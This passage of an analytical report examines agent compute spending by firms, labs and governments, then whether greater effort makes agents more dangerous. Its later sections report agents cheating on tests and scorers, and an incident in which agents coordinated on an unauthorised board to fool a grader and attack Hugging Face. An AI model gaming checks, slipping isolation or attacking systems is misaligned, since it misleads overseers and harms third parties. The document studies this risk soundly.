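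Ramp also recorded almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September, but the number of tokens rose because prices fell. In the week ending 23 October, firms on Ramp spent 8.9% more on tokens than in the same week a month earlier, but used 37.1% more of them. The average price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models dropped from $0.76 to $0.56 per million tokens, so $1,000 would have bought about 1.3 billion tokens in September and 1.8 billion in October.

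A dollar cap therefore allows more effort whenever the price of tokens falls, even if nobody raises the cap. The gain in effort is probably smaller than the gain in tokens, since the average price fell partly because firms switched to smaller models that need less computing power per token. Ramp's token figures come from users of its token-management product, a smaller group that Ramp says does not represent all AI spending on its platform.

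### Weekends and working hours

If agents worked around the clock without human direction, businesses would use nearly as many tokens on Sundays as on other days, or about 14% of the week's total. Stevens (2026) reported on 30 November, in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, that Sunday's share in Ramp's data fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Card transactions follow the same pattern, with 6.5% on Sundays. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

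The measure counts tokens, so a firm that uses a thousand times as many tokens as another has a thousand times the weight. If token use is as concentrated as spending, the 6.3% mostly reflects the habits of the top 1% and suggests that most of their use is tied to the working week.

The finding is still consistent with a good deal of unsupervised work. Suppose that some agents run evenly through all seven days and that 5% of all other use falls on Sunday. The agents could then account for about 14% of all tokens and still produce a Sunday share of 6.3%. If 6.5% of other use fell on Sunday, as it does for card transactions, the 6.3% figure would rule out such agents. We can't tell from the total alone which assumption is right.

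Sunday use probably grew over the period even though its share of the total fell. It would have grown if total use rose by more than about 56%, and total use rose by 37% in a single month this autumn. Agents that respond to customers' messages or programmers' changes will be busiest on weekdays, whether or not anyone is watching them.

Agents are common. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to several hundred models. Requests in which the model called an external tool, which the paper classes as agentic, grew from almost none of the tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens and probably has more than its share of software developers, but its records still suggest that low use on Sundays doesn't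 mean firms rarely use agents. More plausibly, people start agents during the working day and most runs finish before the weekend.

### Spending per employee and effort per task

None of these figures measures effort on a single task, since a large bill may cover many small ones. A firm with ten employees that spends $10,200 a month on each spends $102,000 in total. Ramp would record the same amount whether that money paid for answering routine customer enquiries or for eight attempts, at $12,500 each, at AISI's simulated network attack.

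Spending by department is only weak evidence of whether the money goes to many small efforts or a few large ones. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, but engineering includes both small repairs and agents that work on a codebase for hours. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and that growth probably consists of many small tasks. Kharazian expects such work to rely on cheaper, faster models.

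Records of individual accounts don't establish how unevenly spending is spread either. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) examined 39 organisations, many of them single developers, whose members had chosen to publish their use of AI coding tools. Spending over 120 days ranged from $85 to $118,000, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. However, people who publish their token use are not a random sample, and Wong and Das work for a company that sells tools for tracking AI costs. The paper also notes that a large total may reflect either wasteful use or a large amount of work, and this applies equally to Ramp's index.

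The data also omit the deployers who most worry the objection's supporters. Ramp's index covers only American businesses, so it leaves out governments. A laboratory that runs its own model does not pay itself for the tokens, so even a very large internal run would appear in neither Ramp's payments nor Anthropic's revenue (discussed in "Laboratories, governments and large firms at full effort"). If laboratories use their own models as heavily as Ord and Stix and colleagues expect, the real gap between the highest-spending deployers and the median one is wider than any of these figures.

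## Laboratories, governments and large firms at full effort

Premise 2, that some deployers will pay for near-maximal effort on tasks they value highly, depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and rich firms. The best evidence would be a record, for a single task, of what it was worth, what the deployer spent and why the agent stopped. Few such records are public, and most published figures are again totals for a person, a company or a month.

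### Why laboratories face different limits

A laboratory can run its own model at cost, while its customers pay the list price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers. A dollar's worth of Claude therefore cost the company about 15 cents to provide. Under the power law used earlier for a $100 million task, a deployer who pays 15 cents on the dollar should use about 3.6 times as much compute as one who pays full price. That increase is small compared with the thousandfold and millionfold increases Ord has in mind.

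Even this advantage may not exist in practice. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". While customers are waiting, the company could sell any compute it uses itself, so an internal task effectively costs it close to the customer's price. This applies Stratechery's argument about opportunity cost to a company that rents most of its chips.

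Weak demand for AI could lead to companies running their own agents more. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If it had too few customers to use all the chips, it could run its own agents on them at almost no extra cost.

Laboratories also have models that nobody else can buy. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematics is a natural place to look for near-maximal effort, because it is one of the fields with the strongest evidence that large efforts pay off. But we can't tell from the number of manuscripts how much OpenAI spent on any one of them. If they cost an average of $10,000 each, the total would be about $7 million, and OpenAI could have spent most of it on the two or three hardest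 problems.

Research gains can compound inside a laboratory, because a better agent speeds up the work of building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and may never do so. Much smaller gains are already valuable, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A discovery that made this compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $59 million over those six months, which puts an ordinary research question in the same class as the $100 million task.

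Rivalry gives the laboratories even more to lose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If the laboratories believe this, they are in something like the contest described earlier.

Some independent evidence suggests that the gains are real. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and published its findings in November 2026. According to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did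 not explain the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with significant uncertainty. However, staff told METR that the benefit came mainly from AI assisting people, and much less from AI working alone. These findings are good evidence that laboratories have a reason to use their models heavily, but they don't show that laboratories leave an agent running on one question at enormous cost.

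### What Anthropic and OpenAI run internally

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on figures Anthropic published in September. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it screened more than a billion in August. That averages about one action per agent every 80 seconds, day and night, so most of the agents were probably busy.

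Their cost can only be estimated. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, estimated that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At $0.56 per million tokens, the average price that firms on Ramp paid in October, 30,000 such agents would cost about $12 million a week. A research project that Anthropic ran in the spring cost $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, the 30,000 agents would cost about $113 million a week. Anthropic's compute bill averaged $344 million a week in the first half of the year, so the agents may account for 3% to 33% of it.

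Both totals are very large, but the effort per task could still be modest. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so there were fewer than six agents per employee. That looks like many people each running several jobs at once. But this is only an average, and one team could have had 5,000 agents on a single problem while everyone else had very few.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large chunks under close direction. It does none of the measured work fully autonomously. These percentages describe Claude's role in the work and don't measure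 how much was spent on compute for each task.

The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a New York Times column from March 2026, reports that an OpenAI engineer used 210 billion tokens in a week, more than any other employee. By Erdil's estimate, that is the output of 300 agents running continuously. At Ramp's October price, the tokens would have cost an outside customer about $118,000. The column also mentions a Claude Code user whose bill exceeded $150,000 in a month.

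Some of this consumption was probably for show, because OpenAI ranked its employees by token use on an internal leaderboard, which gave them a reason to use tokens on tasks of little value. Staff at the laboratories have unlimited use of their companies' models, and one OpenAI employee told the columnist that such heavy use did not seem sustainable. Still, OpenAI let one employee use more than $100,000 of compute, at customer prices, in a week.

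Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted by thezvi, claims that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does, but gives no source in the quoted passage. The New York Times columnist, who coded with Claude for four or five hours a day for part of the year, used only a few million tokens in all. The OpenAI engineer used tens of thousands of times as many in one week, so a ratio of 10,000 is possible for the heaviest user at a laboratory. Nothing suggests this ratio is typical of laboratory staff, and it compares use per person rather than per task.

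Outsiders do not know how much effort Anthropic puts into its most valuable tasks, because the company keeps that information secret. METR's researchers saw some relevant figures, on Anthropic's spending on running agents over time and on what agents spent on a set of internal test tasks. But Anthropic could remove anything from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate AI development too.

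### How much effort the laboratories could afford

Total computing power sets an upper limit on effort. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much each leading laboratory had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

| Laboratory | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | What is known about its use |
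|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Research, training and serving users |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | Research, training and serving users |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly in two data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | About half of Google's total goes to its cloud business, which also serves DeepMind's models |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Part of Meta's 2.3 million | The rest mainly selects posts and advertisements |

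Epoch AI estimates the world's working total at around 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. The five laboratories together probably had less than half of that. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download, and to systems for images, biology and recommendations.

These quantities are large enough for the efforts that worry Ord. At his figure of a dollar a day for ordinary use, a million times the normal effort would cost about $1 million a day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. One task at that level of effort would take less than 1% of this spending, so the company could run it without new funds or a new data centre, and without noticeably slowing its other work.

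The capacity is also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than everyone else: they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI presents this as a simple extrapolation and expects the growth to slow unless the whole industry builds faster, which would take dramatic economic change. If the two companies gained even half of that share, the gap between the computing power a laboratory and an ordinary deployer can use on one task would widen further.

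### Shortages and an $18,000 research result

Laboratories have to ration compute. When it announced a new agreement with Amazon in April 2026, Anthropic admitted that rapid growth in consumer use had made its service slower and less reliable, especially at peak hours. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. A May study summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Money alone could not solve the problem, because most of the capacity Anthropic wanted to buy did not yet exist. In June, the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay its compute bill for seven years at the rate of the first half.

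Anthropic seems to have expanded its own work during this shortage. It would weaken premise 2 if laboratories had cut back instead. Tom's Hardware compared the company's spending in the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. Spending on compute for paying customers grew 2.3 times, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Serving customers took at most 44% of the compute bill in the earlier period and at most 27% in the later one. Part of the fall may reflect cheaper ways of running the models. Even so, Anthropic used most of its compute for its own purposes while customers were waiting.

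That choice was expensive, though it cost Anthropic much less than the extra $40 billion it would have earned by selling the $5.9 billion of compute at the same return as the rest. Customers would not have bought that much at the same price, and a laboratory that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell. Still, the decision fits the view that laboratories expect more from their research than from additional sales.

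Training new models, thousands of smaller experiments and the agents that help run them all compete for the internal share of compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and customers. An agent that ran for months on one question would take capacity from other researchers. Anthropic says that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, which gives some idea of how small one team's share can be.

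People's attention is also limited, and in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can check it. Longer unsupervised runs would avoid that bottleneck, but only if the agents make good decisions along the way. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had steered a working session in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64%. This suggests that very long runs are becoming a better use of compute, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic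 deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong.

Anthropic's essay also contains the clearest record of effort on a single research task, though the effort was small. The company had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

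Anthropic presents this as the first demonstration of Claude carrying out an open-ended research project from beginning to end, so the task mattered to the company. Scarce compute doesn't explain the low cost either, since the company's main internal platform supplied 800 agent-hours about every minute and a half in August. If safety work received 6% of the $5.9 billion, it had almost $14 million a week, and $18,000 would be about a thousandth of that. Even a tenth of that safety budget would have covered far more than $18,000.

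A better explanation is that the score had already reached 97% of the maximum, so another $18,000 could have added at most three percentage points. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, and raising the score from 97% to 99% would probably not have fixed that. Under the stopping rule, rich and poor deployers would both stop here, because the chance of further success had almost stopped rising.

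Other successes in the essay follow the same pattern. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, which must have been extremely costly. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which tested one setting after another, found the cause in about two hours and confirmed the fix. The company might have paid for months of agent time if the problem had required it. A low bill for a successful task is therefore weak evidence of how much the deployer would have spent if the agent had kept failing.

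Laboratories also have tasks on which extra effort keeps improving the result. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results compare models, not budgets, but they show that laboratories have research tasks that can be checked automatically, and earlier evidence suggests that large budgets work best on such tasks. A faster training program also saves money every time someone uses it.

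Laboratories are likely to put near-maximal effort into a single task. They have the compute and the motive, they give staff unlimited use of their models, and they keep most of their capacity for themselves during a shortage. But no public record shows such an effort. The one well-documented research project cost about as much as a used car, and the estimates of total use could reflect many small tasks.

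### Large firms

Outside firms pay the list price, usually wait for a model's release, and have no claim on a laboratory's compute when it runs short. But many now spend heavily. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more grew about twelvefold in a year, from fewer than 1,000.

Descriptions of heavy use suggest that most of this money goes to many separate tasks. The programmers interviewed for the Indian Express column mostly used groups of agents in parallel to build and maintain large pieces of software. One start-up founder found a loophole in a design company's product that gave him about $70,000 of Claude tokens for $20 a month. He used them to build six projects at once, an average of just under $12,000 of tokens per project. With tokens almost free, he started more projects,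 though he may also have put more effort into each than he would have at full price.

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, came closer to one large effort. In July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows that rewrote it in 11 days, producing 535,496 lines. If each workflow kept one agent running at Erdil's rate, the job took about 55 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $31,000 at Ramp's October price. With ten agents in each workflow, it would cost about $310,000. Both figures are estimates based on the size of the job, and a large firm could afford either.

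A rewrite suits this approach unusually well. The existing program shows what the new version should do, its tests can check the result, and the work divides into pieces that agents can handle in parallel. The work is also finite, so once agents have converted every file and passed every test, they have little reason to continue, however much money remains. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so the project is better evidence of what a laboratory can do with its own software than of what an independent firm would buy.

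Drug discovery and finance are harder to judge. A successful drug can be worth billions of dollars, far more than the $100 million in the earlier example. Agents can search for promising molecules and predict how they will behave, but the company then needs years of laboratory experiments and clinical trials to confirm that a drug works in patients. Once the agents' predictions stop improving, buying more of their time only produces more candidates than anyone can test. A firm with a fast automated laboratory would reach that limit later, so it would have a reason to spend more.

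In finance, an advantage loses value as rivals discover it, so trading firms compete to be the first to exploit patterns in company reports. They can test a strategy on past prices immediately, but this is a weak check because a search through enough strategies will find one that would have made money by luck. A firm that judges its agents by this test can spend a great deal and end up with a worse strategy.

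Results can be checked more reliably in cyber security, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A flaw in widely used software can also affect thousands of companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access for defensive work. By then, the defenders' main difficulty was repairing flaws quickly enough. A defender with a long list of unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more, so it may do best to spend less on searching, even if the stakes are enormous. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can also stop searching once it has one.

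Large firms are therefore likely to make a near-maximal effort on some software and security work, where results can be checked reliably and a failure would be very costly. For drugs and trading, this is still a guess based on how much success is worth. The Bun rewrite shows that one engineer can direct a very large effort, but not what a firm would spend on a task that agents could not finish.

### Governments

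Governments have the strongest motives to run agents at full effort, though there is less public evidence about them than about laboratories or large firms. Ord fears that a government might direct a laboratory in its own country. That government would not need to buy anything on the open market, so even perfect records of customers' spending might not reveal what it was doing.

In the best-known public contracts, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025 to develop AI for national security, including agents. That ceiling covers a whole programme of work, so it doesn't show how much the department spent on running models. It is not especially large by commercial standards. Anthropic's five biggest customers paid an average of more than eight times that amount each in the first nine months of 2026.

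A department that spent the full $200 million contract on a single target could pay for 16,000 attempts, at the $12,500 per attempt estimated earlier for AISI's simulated network attack. But a government with many targets would probably divide its budget, and each target might then receive a few thousand dollars' worth of agent time.

Governments keep secret how they divide such budgets, so the effort spent per task in defence and intelligence is unknown. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units classify their targets, their methods and often their tools. A contract can show which company a department pays and the most it may spend, but outsiders cannot tell whether the money bought office assistants for thousands of staff or one long search for a flaw in an enemy's network.

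AISI's testing is the government work with the best public records, and its runs on hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average. The budgets are small because the tests are meant to compare many models under the same conditions. They don't show what a government would spend on a real attack, or on defending a power grid against one.

Some of the most feared uses of AI agents would need little effort per task. Anthropic warns that highly automated organisations could monitor whole populations and tailor manipulation to each individual. Both would be very expensive in total, but the work would consist of millions of small, similar tasks. A government that paid ten cents per person to read every citizen's messages could spend millions of dollars without any single run using more effort than an ordinary customer's. This is a serious danger, but it is different from the one in premise 2.

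Military and intelligence rivalry fits the premise much better. When two states search the same software for flaws, each has a reason to match the other's spending, and both can tell whether an attack works. Deadlines are often loose, since an agency may prepare for years before using the flaws it has found. The contest model predicts the largest budgets under these conditions.

Governments would still have to obtain the compute. Laboratories and cloud companies have committed most of the chips that run the most capable models to other work, and a state without leading laboratories would have to use weaker models or buy access abroad. The United States could presumably get priority from companies on its territory, as states have done with other industries in wartime. At present, near-maximal effort by a government is a supposition based on motive and capacity, and the public contracts do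 not show whether any government has used an AI agent in this way.

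## Whether more effort makes an agent more dangerous

An agent can be dangerous because it helps an owner who wants to do harm, or because it does harm that its owner never wanted. Premise 3, that more effort makes an agent more dangerous, is easiest to support when the owner wants to do harm, since a bigger budget clearly makes agents better at hacking. The premise is harder to support for misbehaviour that nobody asked for. More effort makes such misbehaviour more likely when a fake success scores as well as a real one, especially if the agent has little chance of succeeding honestly.

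### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to put more effort into a task is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. If n is 1, the deployer gets an ordinary answer. As n grows, the chosen answer becomes less typical of the model. Statisticians measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

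The formula follows from ranking the model's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers has rank u with probability density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers. Their average ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided no two answers have the same score.

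The distance is 1.8 for 16 answers, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million. Going from 10,000 answers to a million costs a hundred times as much but adds only 4.6. Multiplying the number of answers by 625, the ratio of spending between Ramp's top 1% and its median firm, adds at most 6.4. On this measure, optimization pressure grows very slowly with spending.

Behaviour can change suddenly even when the distance grows slowly. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the score and beats every honest answer. The best of 16 answers will exploit the flaw in about one task in 6,000, the best of 10,000 in about one task in ten, and the best of a million in almost every task. Someone who tested the model by drawing 16 answers per task would probably never see the exploit that a deployer rich enough to draw a million would get on nearly every task.

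### When the score is wrong

Whether the winning answer is any good depends on the errors in the score. Write the score as the answer's true value plus an error, and suppose that the two are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread. A high score then owes as much to value as to error, so half of the gain from selection is real, however large n is. The deployer gets less than the score promises, but more effort still brings better answers. (True value here means value to the deployer, so a very good answer could still harm someone else.)

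The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. If the true value has no such tail, the top-scoring answer among a very large number is almost always the one with the largest error, like the restaurant that bought its reviews. The table compares the two cases, with gains measured in standard deviations of true value. The heavy-tailed figures assume that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

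| Answers drawn | Distance from ordinary answers | Real gain, normal error | Real gain, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a deployer who pays for a million answers ends up with one that scores higher but is worse than the one a deployer gets by drawing 16.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result. They studied how the average true value of answers that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the score's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the average rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the average falls back to that of an unselected answer. They note that this set-up could describe a satisficer that picks at random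 among acceptable actions. A satisficer with a very demanding standard can therefore go wrong in the same way as a maximiser.

They also proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its ordinary behaviour, because it only has to exploit an enormous error very rarely. A small KL divergence from that behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

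Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are models trained to score answers as people would, to find out which kind of error is realistic. They tested the first on text written by a language model, and its scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Tests on random text gave the same result for the second model but were ambiguous for the first. However, the researchers suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails. Scores based on software tests or an agent's actions on a live computer system may also have quite different errors from scores for short texts.

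Over-optimization also appears in experiments, where true performance first rises and then falls as selection or training optimizes the score more strongly. Kwa and colleagues credit the term to Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 found this pattern when training moved a model too far from its starting point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes such falls to errors that reward models make on unusual answers, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n inevitably over-optimizes once n is large enough.

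A better selection rule can prevent this fall in accuracy, at least on these problems. *From Curiosity to Caution* also tested a pessimistic rule, which gives a score less weight when there is less reason to rely on it. With this rule, accuracy kept improving as n grew. The same budget can therefore make answers better or worse, depending on how the deployer chooses among them.

### Longer runs and hacking ability

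AISI's hacking tests give the clearest evidence of how effort affects what an agent can do, because they change the token budget while keeping the model the same. AISI measures a model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. On a trend fitted to the strongest models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours.

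AISI had estimated that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Using 20 times as many tokens today therefore lengthens the horizons about as much as roughly a year of improvement in the models. Neither a better model nor more cooperating agents can explain the gain, so in this case effort was the cause.

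But even the most expensive of AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, so a criminal could benefit from such a budget without being among the highest-spending deployers. The very rich may still have an advantage, since the latest models AISI tested scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

Better models can also make large budgets unnecessary. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in this set with only 2.5 million tokens. More effort could hardly have improved those results. A budget limit that keeps one model from completing a dangerous task may therefore not stop its successor.

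In all these tests, AISI asked the agents to hack. The results are good evidence that more effort helps a malicious owner, but they don't show that it makes agents disobey a well-meaning one.

### Cheating when honest success is unlikely

Many agents' tasks have only two scores, pass and fail, so an agent can't win with an absurdly high score. A deployer who keeps buying attempts until one passes may still end up with a cheat. If each attempt has a chance s of honest success and a chance c of cheating successfully, the probability that the first pass is a cheat is

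c/(c + s)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With s at 10% and c at 0.1%, about 1% of passes are cheats, however many attempts the deployer can pay for. But if the task is impossible, s is zero and every pass is a cheat. Sixteen attempts then have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one pass, while 10,000 attempts are practically certain to produce one.

This is the best theoretical support for premise 3. Under the stopping rule, a deployer with $100 million at stake continues through failures that would make someone with $500 at stake give up. The longer the agent keeps failing, the more likely it is that it can't solve the task honestly. The richest deployers therefore continue longest on the tasks where a pass is most likely to be fake.

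METR found that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in a campaign newsletter. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tested coding agents, found much more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. It found no significant change in cheating over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to cause cheating by itself, although *EvilGenie* could not rule out that newer models had shifted their cheating to harder tasks.

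*SpecBench* (2026) directly tested whether longer searches lead to more cheating. Coding agents repeatedly improved their programs using one set of tests, and the study compared their scores on those tests with how well the programs worked in realistic use. The gap never disappeared, however long the agents searched, and in several settings it grew, especially in the worst cases. Longer searches gave agents more chances both to improve their programs honestly and to find ways to cheat. Whether honest improvement or cheating prevailed depended on whether the tests rewarded what users would need.

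Long runs may be worse than many short ones if an agent remembers its earlier cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games that they could win by cheating, with a memory of the previous games. The models that cheated often needed several games to find the cheat, but almost always used it again once they had. If an agent has a 5% chance of discovering the cheat in each game and cheats every time from then on, it will cheat on average in about a quarter of the games in a run of ten and about four-fifths in a run of a hundred. The two other models tested did not cheat at all in this set-up, so a long run gives an agent more opportunity to cheat but does not mean that it will.

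More reasoning doesn't affect all models alike either. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models whose extra training had included some examples of cheating. A monitor measured signs of cheating in the models' internal activity, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning strengthened these signs in Llama and Falcon models but had a weaker or even opposite effect in Qwen models. This evidence is only indirect because the monitor didn't measure actual cheating.

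The largest known distortion comes from a test in which METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR treated cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it treated cheating as success. Someone who saw only the scores could therefore think that the model could handle tasks 24 times as long as those it could complete without cheating.

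METR does not consider either figure robust. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range is so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Cheating must have been especially common on those tasks. They require a lot of effort, but they are also the hardest, and METR did not compare different budgets on the same tasks, so its results can't separate the effect of effort from that of difficulty.

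Capability alone does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. METR believed the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research work, yet METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested on the same agent software. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Poor containment contributed too, because some of the cheating involved information that the test was supposed to hide.

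### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI system can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

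The agents behaved much like the broomstick that floods the workshop. Within hours, they had found a shortcut that gave the right answer to any of their tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also read a record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to make the shortcut look honest. They could already get a pass, which was the best possible score, so the later work served only to make the pass more certain.

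Large budgets helped the agents get that far. Wijk and colleagues report that some could run for many days, and the attack began more than two days after the first message on the main board. The agent that created the board shared its notes with a newcomer working on the same task, partly because the newcomer had a much larger budget left. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents.

A tighter cap on each agent might not have prevented this, because the board preserved the agents' discoveries after their runs ended. New agents arrived on 10 and 11 July and quickly joined the work. Some agents recruited others that were low on budget to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks, since the recruits had less to lose. Lower caps would have put more agents in that position. But activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably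 because something outside their runs had shut them down.

The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. Best-of-n attempts are independent and the deployer keeps only one, but here the message board made each agent's discoveries available to all the others. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems, hundreds joined the attack.

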